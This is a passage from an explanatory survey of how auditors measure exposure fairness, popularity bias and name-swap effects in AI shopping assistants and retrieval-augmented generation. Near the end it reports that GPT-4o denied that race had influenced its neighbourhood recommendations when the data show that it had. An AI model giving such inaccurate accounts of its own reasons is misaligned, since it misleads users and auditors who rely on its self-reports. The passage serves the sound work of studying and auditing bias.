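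Adding up exposure across people with different needs can hide a complete failure. Suppose 50 shoppers have concrete walls and 50 have shelves to put up, and an assistant recommends the light drill to the first group and the hammer drill to the second. Each drill was right for 50 people and was recommended to 50 people, so the unfairness measure of Biega and colleagues is zero, though every shopper got the wrong drill. Their method would prevent this because it also sets a minimum quality for each ranking, but an auditor who used only the fairness measure could report no problem.

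Even for a single need, auditors need a source of merit scores. Biega and colleagues use the ranking system's own relevance scores as the best available proxy. An assistant does not publish such scores, and if it did, they might contain the bias under investigation. For physical products, an auditor could use independent laboratory tests, which cover some categories well and others hardly at all. The swap experiment of Monaco and colleagues does not need merit scores, because the page's content stays the same under every name.

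Biega and colleagues describe cases in which a system should ignore merit and give everyone the same attention, such as when it lists election candidates on an information site. An assistant that summarises the parties in an election is in a similar position, so an auditor could reasonably compare how many words and caveats it gives each party.

### Ranking pages for a machine reader

The classic formulas are much easier to apply one step earlier, when the assistant searches the web. In this process, called retrieval-augmented generation, a search component ranks pages and passes the top few to the model, which writes its answer from them. There is still a ranked list, but a model reads it instead of a person. Researchers can measure how a page's position affects the model's use of it by reordering the pages and running the question again.

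Kim and Diaz (2024), in *Towards Fair RAG*, describe how exposure can be unfair. For example, a search for running shoes might find four equally relevant pages from different shoe companies. If the model reads only the top two and the ranking never changes, the other two companies will probably be missing from every answer. They lose more than they would on an ordinary results page, where some people scroll down.

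Kim and Diaz therefore replace the gradual decline in human attention with a cutoff, giving a weight of 1 to each of the first *k* pages and 0 to the rest. If *m* pages are equally useful and *m* is larger than *k*, the fair exposure for each is *k*/*m*. Suppose eight pages about drills are equally useful and the language model reads five. A fixed ranking gives five pages an exposure of 1 and the other three 0, while a fair system gives each page 0.625 on average.

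One way to make exposure fairer is to draw the pages at random, one after another, with better odds for pages that score higher. A setting, α, controls the odds. At high values the order hardly changes, and at zero every page has the same chance. Merit here means that the model does better on the task with the page than without it, regardless of whether a person would judge the page relevant.

The study tested twelve combinations of search method and language model on seven tasks, sampling 100 rankings for each question. At the mildest level of randomness, answer quality matched or beat that of the fixed ranking for all twelve combinations on a text-writing task and for eight of twelve on a classification task. Only three of those 24 differences were statistically significant, and all three were improvements. Close to complete randomness, quality fell for every combination, in most cases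 significantly.

Fairness at the search stage carried over only partly to the answer. Using a separate model to judge which pages supported each answer, Kim and Diaz found that fairer retrieval generally led to fairer use of the sources. But the models also used fewer of the pages they received, and when most pages were only slightly useful, they relied on a few and their use of sources became more unequal again. An auditor who checks only the search stage could therefore overestimate how fairly an assistant treats its sources. Kim and Diaz also note that if publishers earn money whenever a model uses their pages, some may be paid for irrelevant material when the order of pages is randomised.

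The experiments used small, older models on tasks with reference answers, which let the researchers tell whether a page had helped. "Which drill should I buy?" has no reference answer, so their definition of merit does not transfer directly to shopping. An auditor could instead ask people to rate the advice with and without a page, but this would cost much more.

The assumption that a model pays equal attention to everything it reads holds for some models and fails for others. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) found that models recommended a hotel 2.1 percentage points less often when it was second in the list than when it was first, and 3.7 points less often when it was fifth. If a model picks exactly one of five hotels each time, second place has a weight of about 0.91, compared with 0.63 under the logarithmic formula. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, though, the advantage of first place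 was about 26 points. If the other four places were equally likely to be picked, each would have a weight of about 0.36. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a study of AI shoppers, a model choosing between two product cards in a screenshot also favoured the first, though less strongly as the price difference grew.

The wording of a page also affects a model that reads it. *A Cue's Hidden Price* reports that GPT-4o was indifferent to whether a rating read 4.8 out of 5 or 9.6 out of 10, but that saying nine in ten buyers kept a product, rather than that one in ten returned it, had as much effect as a price difference of 22.3%. Auditors therefore have to estimate a model's position weights from pages with matched wording, or they will mistake the effect of wording for the effect of position.

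Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, estimated weights from a model's behaviour instead of assuming them. They put questions with two equally acceptable answers to four open models, for example a choice between a man and a woman who had both held the stated occupation. They then varied which group the page in each position favoured. If *E*ₚ is the lean of the pages in position *p*, from −1 to +1, the lean of the answers is approximately

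*R* = Σₚ *w*ₚ *E*ₚ + *L*,

where *w*ₚ is the weight of the position and *L* is the model's own lean without any pages. With weights of 0.4 and 0.2 and a lean of 0.1, a first page that favours group A and a second that favours group B give *R* = 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. If the model always answers, it chooses group A in 65% of cases and group B in 35%. The formula predicted the lean for new arrangements of pages in 17 of the 24 settings they tried. The weights differed between models, and some were negative, meaning that a page in that position pushed the answers away from the group it favoured.

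Zhao and colleagues use the same mathematics of position as the exposure researchers but disagree with them about its purpose. They argue that a retrieved page usually has no claim to fair treatment, so what matters is whether the final answers are balanced. Kim and Diaz are concerned with the page's owner, who may lose readers or payment if the page never reaches the model. Their concern fits well for a magazine that reviews drills. A drill maker cares mostly about the answer, and may depend on a page someone else owns.

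Outsiders can do part of this audit with OpenAI's API, which lists the pages returned by a search. They can count how often each site appears and compare the counts for equally useful sites. But the list does not show which pages influenced the answer, and the consumer website may run a different search.

Fair exposure for pages also does not guarantee fair exposure for brands. Suppose the search gives eight drill reviews an equal chance of being read, and seven discuss DeWalt while one discusses the small manufacturer. If the model reads five of them, each review has an exposure of 0.625. Before the model decides which brand to recommend, it has seen the small manufacturer's review in only 62.5% of answers, but it has seen at least four DeWalt reviews every time.

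## Popularity bias and the baseline it is measured against

People buy and write about DeWalt drills more than drills from a small manufacturer, so an assistant that often recommends DeWalt may only be reflecting the market. An auditor who calls the assistant biased is comparing it with a baseline, such as naming every brand equally often, naming each brand in proportion to its sales, or naming brands about as well known as those the shopper usually buys. Two auditors with different baselines can reach opposite verdicts on the same answers.

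### The standard measures

Researchers use the term popularity bias in three senses, according to *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026). It can mean that the recommended items are very popular, that a system concentrates its recommendations on a few items, or that a user receives items that are more popular than their taste would suggest. In the formulas below, *s*ᵢ is the popularity of item *i*, such as its share of sales, *q*ᵢ is its share of all the recommendations collected in the audit, and *n* is the number of items in the catalogue.

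Average recommended popularity is

ARP = Σᵢ *q*ᵢ *s*ᵢ.

Popularity bias can be measured by dividing the average popularity of the recommended items by that of the whole catalogue. A ratio above 1 means that the recommended items are, on average, more popular than items picked at random. The version that Schirmer and colleagues list counts each recommended item once, no matter how many answers it appears in.

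The long-tail share is the sum of *q*ᵢ over the less popular items. Auditors have to decide where the tail begins, for example by excluding the best sellers that together make up 80% of sales.

Coverage and the Gini index do not use popularity figures at all. The formula *G* = 1 − *m*/*n*, for *m* brands that share the recommendations equally, is a special case of the full Gini index. With the items sorted from least to most recommended, and *i* now standing for an item's place in that order,

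*G* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (2*i* − *n* − 1) *q*ᵢ.

An auditor can calculate the same index for sales by replacing *q* with *s*, and then check whether the recommendations are more concentrated than the market.

For the match with a user's own taste, Himan Abdollahpouri and colleagues proposed two measures. Popularity lift compares the average popularity of what the system recommends to a user, AP(*r*), with that of the items the user chose in the past, AP(*u*):

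lift = (AP(*r*) − AP(*u*))/AP(*u*).

User popularity deviation sorts items into popular, middling and niche groups. It then compares each group's share of the user's history, *p*, with its share of the recommendations, *r*, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence

½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *r* log₂(*r*/*m*), where *m* = (*p* + *r*)/2.

The result is 0 when the shares match and 1 when they have no group in common.

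Schirmer and colleagues point out that the deviation doesn't show whether recommendations are too popular or too obscure for the user. It is 1 for a fan of niche films who gets only blockbusters, and also for a fan of blockbusters who gets only niche films. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, object to the use of plain averages in popularity lift. A few items usually account for most of the sales or plays, and when the distribution is skewed enough, the average doesn't converge however much data the auditor collects. Auditors can take logarithms of popularity before averaging to reduce the influence of the most popular items, but this also changes the size of the bias they report.

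### Five brands and one repeated answer

Suppose five brands of drill hold 50, 25, 15, 7 and 3% of a market, and an assistant names the top three in every answer. Each of the three then receives a third of the recommendations.

| Measure | Recommendations | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average popularity against the average brand | 30% | 20% | 1.5 times the baseline |
| The same, using logarithms | 26.6% | 13.2% | 2.0 times the baseline |
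| Average popularity against the average purchase | 30% | 34.1% | 0.88 times the baseline |
| Share of the leading brand | 33.3% | 50% | Below its market share |
| Share of the two smallest brands | 0% | 10% | Never named |
| Coverage | 60% | 100% | Two brands missing |
| Gini index | 0.40 | 0.45 | More even than the market |

The assistant favours popular brands according to the ratio in the top row, but the leading brand gets less than its market share, and the recommendations are slightly more even than sales. All three results hold because the assistant favours the top three brands as a group over the bottom two, but within the top three it gives the brand with 15% of the market as much exposure as the brand with 50%.

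A brand picked at random has an expected market share of 20%. The average-purchase row is based on a purchased drill picked at random, which is more likely to come from a large brand. The expected market share of its brand is 0.50² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.07² + 0.03², or 34.1%. The assistant's picks are less popular than the average purchase.

The choice between these two baselines matters when nobody has a complete catalogue. Suppose the auditor discovers five more brands, each with almost no sales. The average brand's share falls from 20% to about 10%, so the ratio in the top row doubles to 3.0, although the assistant's answers haven't changed. The average purchase hardly changes, and its ratio stays at 0.88. An auditor with reliable sales figures for the main brands can therefore use the average purchase as a baseline without finding every tiny competitor. But the resulting ratio can't show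 whether the assistant leaves those competitors out.

The Gini index has a different weakness. It measures only how concentrated the recommendations are, so it would still be 0.40 if the assistant named the three smallest brands in every answer instead of the three largest. An auditor who wants to know whether the concentration benefits popular brands has to check which brands the assistant names.

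Lift depends on the shopper's purchase history. For someone who has only bought the leading brand, the recommendations would have a lift of −40%, because they are less popular than that person's past purchases. For a loyal customer of the smallest brand, the same recommendations would have a lift of +900%. Few people have bought enough drills for either figure to be meaningful. Measures like this work better for films or music, where an auditor can build up a history of hundreds of choices, than for goods that people buy once in ten years.

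### How popular brands get into an answer

In a shop, popularity bias has a well-understood cause. Recorded clicks and purchases shape new recommendations, which lead to more clicks and purchases of the same items. Lichtenberg and colleagues describe this feedback loop as a vicious circle. Suppose drill A has 60 past sales, drill B has 40, and the shop recommends the best seller. Of the next 100 buyers, 50 follow the recommendation and buy A, while the other 50 split in the same proportion as before, with 30 buying A and 20 buying B. A makes 80 of the 100 new sales, and its share of all recorded sales rises from 60% to 70%.

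OpenAI's account of how ChatGPT selects products doesn't mention clicks, so an assistant's preference for popular brands needs another explanation. One possible explanation is how often brands appear in the training text, but outsiders usually can't count this because most companies keep that text private. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) avoided this problem by using OLMo, a family of models whose developers have published all the training text. They counted how often 2,000 names of people, places, organisations, works of art and products, along with their aliases, appeared in 7.4 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). They then gave the models pairs of names and asked which was more popular.

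The popularity ranking derived from the larger of two models had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the ranking by frequency in the training text, where 1 would mean identical orders. For products alone, the correlation was 0.72. The ranking by Wikipedia page views had a correlation of 0.76 with the ranking by training-text frequency. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that training text influences the models' popularity judgments more than real-world popularity does.

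Their evidence is good for the link with training text but weaker for the comparison, because all the correlations they report involve text frequencies and none compares the models' judgements directly with page views. They also kept only the 200 most frequent and 200 least frequent names of each type, which makes correlations over the full set look stronger. Among the frequent products alone, the correlation was 0.43. A mid-sized drill brand would fall in the gap between the two groups. The models were also asked to judge popularity, which is a different task from recommending a product.

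Popularity bias can also enter through the assistant's own searches. GPT-5.5 writes its first search query before it has seen any web page. The questions that Monaco and colleagues asked named no brands, so any brand in that query came from the model's memory. For travel, 45% of the most popular brands that GPT-5.5 mentioned were already in its first query, compared with 7% of the least popular. For insurance, the figures were 8% and 1%. When an assistant searches for a famous cruise line by name, it finds pages about that line, which then appear to confirm a choice the model had already partly made.

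The search results also influence which brands an answer names. Monaco and colleagues compared answers to the same question and found that those based on more similar queries shared more brands, almost to the same degree as they shared more sources. They had expected the brands to be much the same whether or not the queries were similar. The finding would be hard to explain if the brands came only from the model's memory. On GPT-5.5, 95.5% of the brand mentions they checked appeared in at least one of the returned sources, but this doesn't show whether the model got the brands from those sources, because a famous brand is likely to be both in its memory and on the pages.

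Assistants may also have a slower feedback loop than shops. People buy what an assistant recommends and review it online, and those reviews enter the text that trains the next model. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) simulated a faster version of this loop in recommender systems that use language models. Each round added the recommended items to the training data as if users had consumed them. A setting, α, fixed the share of new data that came from recommendations. At the default of 1, users accepted every recommendation, which is an extreme assumption. At 0.5, half of the new data came from real people's choices. The language-model components could amplify popularity bias, and exposure became more polarised over repeated rounds. The simulation used benchmark datasets with known catalogues. Nobody has measured the equivalent loop for ChatGPT, where the delay between a recommendation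 and its effect on training could be a year or more.

### More searches, more mentions

The first study by Monaco and colleagues is the broadest test of popularity bias in assistants that search the web. On 14 October 2026 they put 80 Italian shopping questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar through the API. They asked each question without any description of the buyer and with each of three descriptions, with web search on and off, ten times each, for 19,200 answers in all. They then fitted a line with one point per brand,

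mention rate = *a* + *b* log₁₀(1 + *v*),

where *v* is the average number of Google searches a month for the brand's name in Italy. The slope *b* is their measure of popularity bias. It is the number of percentage points by which the mention rate rises when a brand has ten times as many searches.

The slope was 0.87 with web search off and 0.89 with it on. Mentions rose significantly with popularity in 23 of the 24 combinations of engine, sector and search setting. The most popular fifth of brands received 1.4 to 2.8 times as many mentions and citations as the average brand, depending on the engine.

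These results establish a bias relative to equal treatment, but not relative to a proportional baseline. If the most popular fifth of brands had received every mention, their rate would have been five times the average, so a multiple of 1.4 to 2.8 means that they received about 28 to 56% of mentions. In the five-brand market, the leader is the top fifth of brands. It gets 1.67 times the average number of mentions, which is within the range that Monaco and colleagues observed, yet its share of mentions is well below its share of sales. Determining whether the engines they studied overrepresented or underrepresented popular brands would require knowing what share of all searches went to the top fifth.

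Among brands whose website the researchers knew, ten times as many searches raised the mention rate by about 0.55 of the average rate for that engine and sector. A brand at the average would therefore rise to about 1.55 times its rate, compared with ten times under a proportional baseline. This suggests that the answers flatten differences in popularity, although the minimum of five mentions per brand probably makes them look flatter than they are.

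Google searches for a brand's name are also only a rough measure of its popularity in a particular category. The researchers' data include Zara as a well-known perfume brand and Renault as a well-known car hire brand, though most people who search for those names presumably want clothes or a car. Such noise tends to weaken a measured relationship, so the true slope could be steeper.

Web search made no difference on average because its effects went in opposite directions. The slope changed significantly in four of the twelve pairs of engine and sector. For insurance, it rose from 0.71 to 1.52 on GPT-5.5 and from 0.06 to 0.97 on Perplexity, which hardly ever named an insurer without searching. It fell for travel on GPT-5.5 and for sport on Perplexity. Gemini searched in only 44% of the calls where it could, so its "search on" answers are mostly from memory. The slope was flatter when it did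 search (0.95 against 1.34), but this may be because Gemini chose to search on questions where famous brands mattered less.

Describing the buyer reduced the slope from 0.98 to 0.80 for a buyer who wanted to spend as little as possible, and to 0.85 when only the buyer's attitude to price was different. For a buyer at another stage of life or with other experience, the slope was 0.89, which was not significantly lower than 0.98. Monaco and colleagues suggest that a description turns a general request into a search for a match, so a list of the best-known names no longer answers it. The effect varied, and in insurance the changed attitude to price made the slope steeper on GPT-5.5 and flatter on Gemini. Still, 11 of the 12 significant differences in individual pairs were reductions. Real shoppers often mention a budget or a use, so audits that leave these out may overstate the popularity bias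 that people encounter.

### Salience and search interest

Malthouse and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion. Their audit, with web search off, found only limited evidence of popularity bias, using Kantar's salience score as the measure of popularity. The two most salient cruise lines, Carnival (177) and Royal Caribbean (162), were among the most prominent recommendations, but Viking (70) was also prominent and Disney Cruise Line (111) almost never appeared. In the other four categories, the researchers saw little systematic relationship between salience and prominence.

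They then tried five other signals: advertising spending, press mentions, online conversation, Google searches and Wikipedia page views. Google search interest was the strongest predictor of a brand's mean reciprocal rank, with a correlation of 0.63 after transformations to reduce skew, and it remained the strongest in every version of their statistical model. Online conversation came next. The five signals overlap heavily, so the model's estimate for one may include the influence of another, and the researchers make no causal claim.

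Both audits therefore find that brands with more Google searches do better. They appear to conflict mostly because the teams call different measures "popularity".

Salience's poor showing may partly reflect the data. Kantar tracks mainly the leading brands in each category, so the brands compared differ little in fame, and a relationship that holds across a whole market can disappear within such a narrow range. The scores for power tools and cruises are years older than the models, and the power tool scores cover the whole category, while the question was about cordless drills. Malthouse and colleagues judged the link with salience from charts and did not report a correlation, so it is unclear how weak the link was.

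They also noticed that for drills and hiking jackets, the models preferred expensive brands such as DeWalt, Milwaukee, Patagonia and Arc'teryx to mass-market ones such as Black+Decker and Eddie Bauer. This pattern has little to do with popularity, and it did not hold in the other three categories. If the models do prefer premium brands, an audit that looks only at popularity would miss that preference, which could cost a shopper who rarely uses a drill more than popularity bias does.

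Search interest is also a flawed baseline, because someone who sees a brand in ChatGPT may then look it up on Google. Part of a brand's search volume may therefore be an effect of the recommendations that the auditor is trying to explain. This effect may not be small, since more than a billion people use ChatGPT. An auditor could reduce it by using search figures from before assistants became popular, but older figures describe the current market less accurately.

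### Brands that never appear

The two audits also differ in how they treat brands that the models never name. Malthouse and colleagues analysed 82 brands and scored those that no model recommended as zero. Monaco and colleagues had popularity figures only for brands that met their five-mention cut-off.

Leaving out the brands that no engine names could push the slope either way. An obscure insurer belongs at the bottom left of the chart, and adding it would tend to make the line steeper. Adding a famous brand at the bottom right would flatten it; in the other audit, no engine named Craftsman or Philips.

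Monaco and colleagues tested how much their own cut-off mattered. Raising it from five mentions to ten increased the slope with search off from 0.87 to 1.05. Counting only the brands that each engine itself had mentioned five times increased it to 1.34, and combining the two changes gave 1.61. The measured bias thus nearly doubled without any change in the answers. In all four versions, however, the slopes with search on and off differed by 0.03 or less, so their conclusion about web search does not depend on which of these sets of brands is used. They could not test a cut-off below five because they had no popularity figures for the brands it would add.

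Jack and colleagues started from an outside list, so their audit of 533 brands includes those that never surfaced. They also measured how often a brand that surfaced was then recommended, at each of their five levels of prominence.

| Level of prominence | Surfaces for a relevant question | Surfaces at least once in about 37,000 runs | Recommended when it surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category leaders | 77% | 100% | 25–41% |
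| Established challengers | 60% | 100% | 37–52% |
| Mid-market brands | 23% | 88% | 34–40% |
| Long-tail specialists | 8% | 52% | 25–36% |
| Regional companies | 3% | 48% | 13–26% |

The left-hand column of percentages is for one configuration of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the ranges on the right cover four configurations of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Prominent brands are far more likely to be found. Once found, leaders do no better than specialists and worse than challengers. Jack and colleagues advise leaders to work on their positioning, since so many appearances end without a recommendation.

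The low rates for leaders may have a simpler cause, which is that models recommend only some of the brands they mention. In a later part of the study, the models mentioned an average of 7.7 to 16.4 different brands per answer and recommended 3.3 to 4.9 of them. A model choosing at random from the brands it mentioned would recommend each one 30 to 43% of the time, which is close to the leaders' rates. The comparison between levels also has a selection problem, because a specialist probably comes up mainly for questions that suit it, while a leader comes up for nearly everything, including questions where it is a poor fit.

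The large share of brands that never surfaced needs similarly careful interpretation, because the 37,000 runs came from 215 prompts in 19 sectors, about 11 per sector. A specialist, such as a provider of payroll for restaurants, might have had no suitable question to answer, and rerunning the other prompts would not have helped. Prominence also partly measures how brands get into the answers. The researchers drew the top two levels from lists by G2, a software review site, and the research company Gartner. They name G2 among the authoritative sources that the models read, so a place on such a list may make a brand both prominent by definition and easy to retrieve.

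The choice of search tool clearly affected small brands. Among the specialists that appeared at all, 60% appeared only when the researchers replaced the assistants' built-in search with one of two outside search services, compared with 14% among leaders. Monaco and colleagues found that turning search on did not change the average slope, but their analysis could not include brands too rare to reach the cut-off. Both results can hold if search changes little among brands the engines already mention, while the type of search determines which obscure brands get mentioned at all.

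### Older recommenders as the baseline

Before researchers began auditing assistants in this way, they asked whether a language model would be more biased than the recommender systems it might replace. In 2024, Lichtenberg and colleagues at Amazon built a simple film recommender on a general-purpose model and compared it with traditional systems. They expected it to favour popular films, because its training text probably contained more about them. But it was less biased towards popular films than the traditional systems, even without being told to avoid them.

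That result is compatible with the later audits. The researchers judged each recommendation against the user's own taste for popular films, and they compared the model with systems trained on viewing records, which bring a feedback loop. A model can do better than those systems on this measure and still prefer popular brands when it knows nothing about the shopper. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) split items at the average frequency, compared the models' errors on either side, and concluded that popularity bias persisted. The 2024 experiment also had a film catalogue to match titles against, but an audit of drill recommendations has no such catalogue.

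Lichtenberg and colleagues reject the view that recommending popular items more often is always biased. They accept it if those items are more relevant to the user, and they see harm where the recommendations are more popular than the user's own choices. By this standard, mentioning items more often when they have higher search volume is not by itself evidence of bias.

### When a known brand is good advice

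Recommending less popular items can make advice worse. Schirmer and colleagues tested a common type of recommender on four datasets. On three of them, two of film ratings and one of beer reviews, it tended to recommend items less popular than those users had chosen themselves. Methods that uniformly push recommendations towards niche items increased the mismatch.

For a drill, there are practical reasons to prefer a known brand. Spare batteries and repairs are easier to find, and more buyers have reported on how long the tool lasts. Suppose a famous drill averages 4.5 stars from 10,000 reviews, and a new one averages 4.6 stars from 12. A cautious adviser might assume that an untested drill is worth 4.0 stars and give that assumption the weight of 50 reviews. The new drill's estimate is then

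(12 × 4.6 + 50 × 4.0)/62 ≈ 4.12,

and the famous drill's is still about 4.50. The adviser recommends the famous one without any prejudice about names, because the evidence for it is better.

But the new drill can't gather more reviews if nobody recommends it. Each shopper gets sensible advice, yet the market ends up with fewer competitors. An auditor for consumers and one for small manufacturers could therefore agree on every measurement and disagree about whether there is a problem. Monaco and colleagues acknowledge the case for established brands, but worry that assistants that recommend only a few names in a market could entrench an oligopoly.

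To separate popularity from quality, an auditor needs some independent standard of a good answer. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions, where the standard is the correct option. It measures

PopGap = average of (popularity of the chosen option − popularity of the correct option),

with popularity scores from Wikipedia, for 22 models. If a model chooses a popular option that is correct, the gap is zero, so only mistakes count, and a positive average means that the mistakes lean towards famous names.

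Shopping questions have no single correct answer, but some contain requirements that an auditor can check. For example, an auditor could ask for a drill under €100 with a hammer setting and two batteries, and see whether the wrong answers tend to be drills from popular brands. This would detect popularity bias that overrides a stated need, but not a bias towards famous brands when obscure ones qualify equally.

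When products are otherwise alike, the brand name may matter a great deal. *Incumbent Advantage* reports that a known brand won every time against invented ones with identical specifications, but that brand explained only 1.2% of the variation in rank once the products differed in quality. A preference that mostly breaks ties does shoppers little harm, but a small drill maker could lose most of its recommendations if its product page reads much like everyone else's.

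## Experiments that swap one name or attribute at a time

Swap experiments test whether an assistant recommends a small drill maker less often because of its name or because of its drills, which counting recommendations cannot show.

### From matched CVs to product pages

Monaco and colleagues cite *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, as one of the hiring tests behind the design. In that test, employers favoured CVs with White-sounding names.

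An assistant is easier to test this way than an employer. An employer who received two identical CVs under different names would notice, so researchers have to vary the documents and average over many firms. An assistant in a fresh session has no record of the first copy. The auditor can send both versions of a page, keep every other word of the message the same, and compute

Δ = rank under name B − rank under name A,

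which is positive when name A earns the better place. Under the criterion of equal rank at equal content, Δ should average zero.

A name usually suggests more than the trait the auditor wants to test. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (2017), the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis studied which race people infer from the names used in these experiments. A brand name likewise suggests a price level, a country and a reputation. A swap can show that the name matters but not which association is responsible, so auditors have good reason to try several replacement names.

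### One page, five signatures

Monaco and colleagues took 24 of the shopping questions from their audit, six per sector. For each question, they chose five brands that the assistants had often named, took one page from each brand's website, and removed menus, reviews and related products. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Perplexity's Sonar and DeepSeek V3.2 then ranked the five real pages. The researchers made the page whose average rank was closest to third the target, since it had room to move up or down, and left the other four unchanged.

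On the target page, the researchers replaced every name (brand, product, technologies, codes and web address) with a placeholder, and filled the placeholders in five ways. For the question about the best running shoes, the target page came from ASICS, and its five versions carried these names:

- ASICS and the shoe's real name
- ASICS and an invented product name
- Nike, which Italians search for more often, and the same invented product name
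- Mizuno, which they search for less often, and the same invented product name
- Kervino, a brand that does not exist, and the same invented product name

Each version came as the original text and three rewrites by GPT-5.5. The rewrites used generative engine optimisation, the practice of rewording pages so that assistants will favour them. One put the decisive facts first under short headings, one smoothed the prose, and one took an authoritative tone. The researchers kept a rewrite only if its numbers were unchanged, its length was within 15% of the original, and DeepSeek found no added or missing facts.

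With web search off, a model received the question and the five pages, answered the question with citations, and then ranked all five pages. The researchers used ten page orders, which put every page in every position equally often, and ran each order twice. This produced 38,400 rankings (24 questions × 5 signatures × 4 texts × 20 runs × 4 models).

| Comparison on the target page | Places gained | 95% interval |
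|---|---|---|
| Own brand and product name, against invented ones | 0.44 | 0.23 to 0.69 |
| Real product name against an invented one, both under the own brand | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.27 |
| Own brand against the less-known brand | 0.11 | −0.06 to 0.29 |
| Less-known brand against the invented brand | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.30 |
| Better-known brand against the less-known brand | 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.22 |
| Rewritten text against the original text | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.05 |

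The target page ranked 3.21 on average under its own names and 3.65 under invented ones, a difference of 0.44. The next three rows split that difference: 0.14 for the right product name, 0.11 for the right brand instead of some other real brand, and 0.19 for a real brand instead of an unknown one. The total difference was positive for every model, from 0.24 for DeepSeek to 0.57 for GPT-5.5, and in all four sectors. For comparison, the target page ranked 0.27 places better when it came first in the message than when it came last.

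An average gain of 0.44 places could mean that the page moves up one place in 44 answers out of 100, or four places in 11. The difference matters to a seller whose customers take only the first suggestion. The effect was also uneven across questions. With the original text, three of the 24 pages (from Montblanc, Allianz Direct and Veratour) each gained more than 1.3 places from their true names. Together these gains account for over a third of the average.

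Fame made little difference among real brands that did not own the page. The better-known brand typically had about 240 times as many Google searches as the less-known one, yet it ranked only 0.05 places higher. That difference is not statistically significant, though the interval allows a gain of up to 0.22 places. The models might have ranked a page lower when it was signed by Nike but showed a shoe Nike doesn't make, which could have cancelled the benefit of fame. A further 9,600 rankings tested this on the 15 questions where the two substitute brands could sign the page with real products of their own. Both ranked above the invented brand by similar margins, 0.27 and 0.29 places. The models seem to favor names they have encountered before, almost regardless of how famous those names are.

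Rewording improved the ranking by about 0.02 places, and the interval rules out a gain above 0.05. Monaco and colleagues note that authoritative marketing language overcame a brand's dominance in earlier work, but that those texts contained unverified or fabricated clinical claims. A drill maker that makes only true claims should therefore expect little from rewording its page once the assistant has it. Rewording might still help a search engine find the page, but the experiment did not include search and so could not test this.

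### What the models could guess

Replacing the names on a page may not hide the brand, because a distinctive formula or feature can identify it. The researchers therefore showed each model the target page with all its names replaced and asked which real brand it belonged to. The models were right in 38% of answers overall, with Gemini right in 65% and DeepSeek in 14%. Every answer was right for the two pages from The Ordinary, a skincare brand, and none was right for four other pages.

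The invented-brand version may therefore not always have looked like an unknown brand. If a model recognises a serum from The Ordinary under a made-up name, it might rate the page higher because of the real brand's reputation, and the experiment would understate the penalty for being unknown. It might also rate the page lower as an imitation, and the experiment would then overstate the penalty.

The figure is an upper bound, because the question encourages guessing and the ranking task does not. No ranking answer mentioned the original brand when the page carried another signature. The gain from the true brand was also barely correlated with how often the models had recognised the page (0.10), but with only 24 questions the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.5. The 0.44 probably does not depend on recognition, but this check is too weak to prove it.

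The 0.14 gain from the real product name appears to depend on whether the models recognise the page. On the 13 pages whose brand they guessed correctly in more than 25% of answers, the gain was 0.24 places, but on the remaining 11 it was only 0.03. A model may rank a page lower when it recognises the product but the name on the page is wrong, a problem that a new company would not have.

An invented name like Kervino is also an imperfect stand-in for a new company, because it has no reviews, forum threads or shop listings, while a real new company would have a few. Monaco and colleagues suggest turning search on and testing brands founded after the models' training ended.

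### Swapping the user

Auditors can also keep the request the same and change who seems to be asking. For *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent about 120,000 requests to seven models, all since superseded. The requests asked for five universities, or for five neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some contained no hint of the user's race. Others used a dialect, mentioned a club, job or hobby associated with one group, or ended with a sentence such as "Keep in mind that I am Black".

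The researchers looked up the racial make-up of each recommended place in US government statistics and averaged the share of residents or students who belonged to the user's group. These are GPT-4o's neighbourhoods:

| Cue in the request | Black users | Hispanic users | Asian users | White users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 35.2% | 10.6% | 39.2% |
| Dialect | 12.5% | 35.7% | 10.4% | 38.1% |
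| Associated club, job or hobby | 19.7% | 41.6% | 14.3% | 41.0% |
| Explicit statement | 34.1% | 47.1% | 15.2% | 39.2% |

Dialect had almost no effect on the recommendations, but a hobby or a job shifted them, even though nobody had asked for race to be considered. Users who said they were White got neighbourhoods with the same average White share as users who gave no cue, so the default answer already resembled the answer for a White user. The hobbies and jobs came from lists the models had generated of what is stereotypically associated with each group, so the ordinary details that real people mention would probably have weaker effects.

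Kantharuban and colleagues then had the simulated user ask whether race had influenced the recommendations. When GPT-4o answered no to a Black user, the neighbourhoods it had recommended were still 15.9% Black on average, against 12.5% with no cue. Auditors and users therefore cannot rely on a model's account of its own reasons.

Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025) isolated the attribute further in *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, where "cold start" means that the system knows nothing about the user's tastes. They gave small open models a list of 500 films, songs or universities and asked for the best 20 for "a boy", "a girl", "a German" and so on, or for a user with no description. Action films made up 40.5% of the film list from Google's Gemma 3 4B for a boy and 14.8% for a girl, or about eight films against three. The share was 35.0%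 with no description and 32.0% for "a male". Although "a boy" and "a male" name the same gender, the first raised the share above the neutral list and the second lowered it, so the direction of a measured bias can depend on the wording of the cue.

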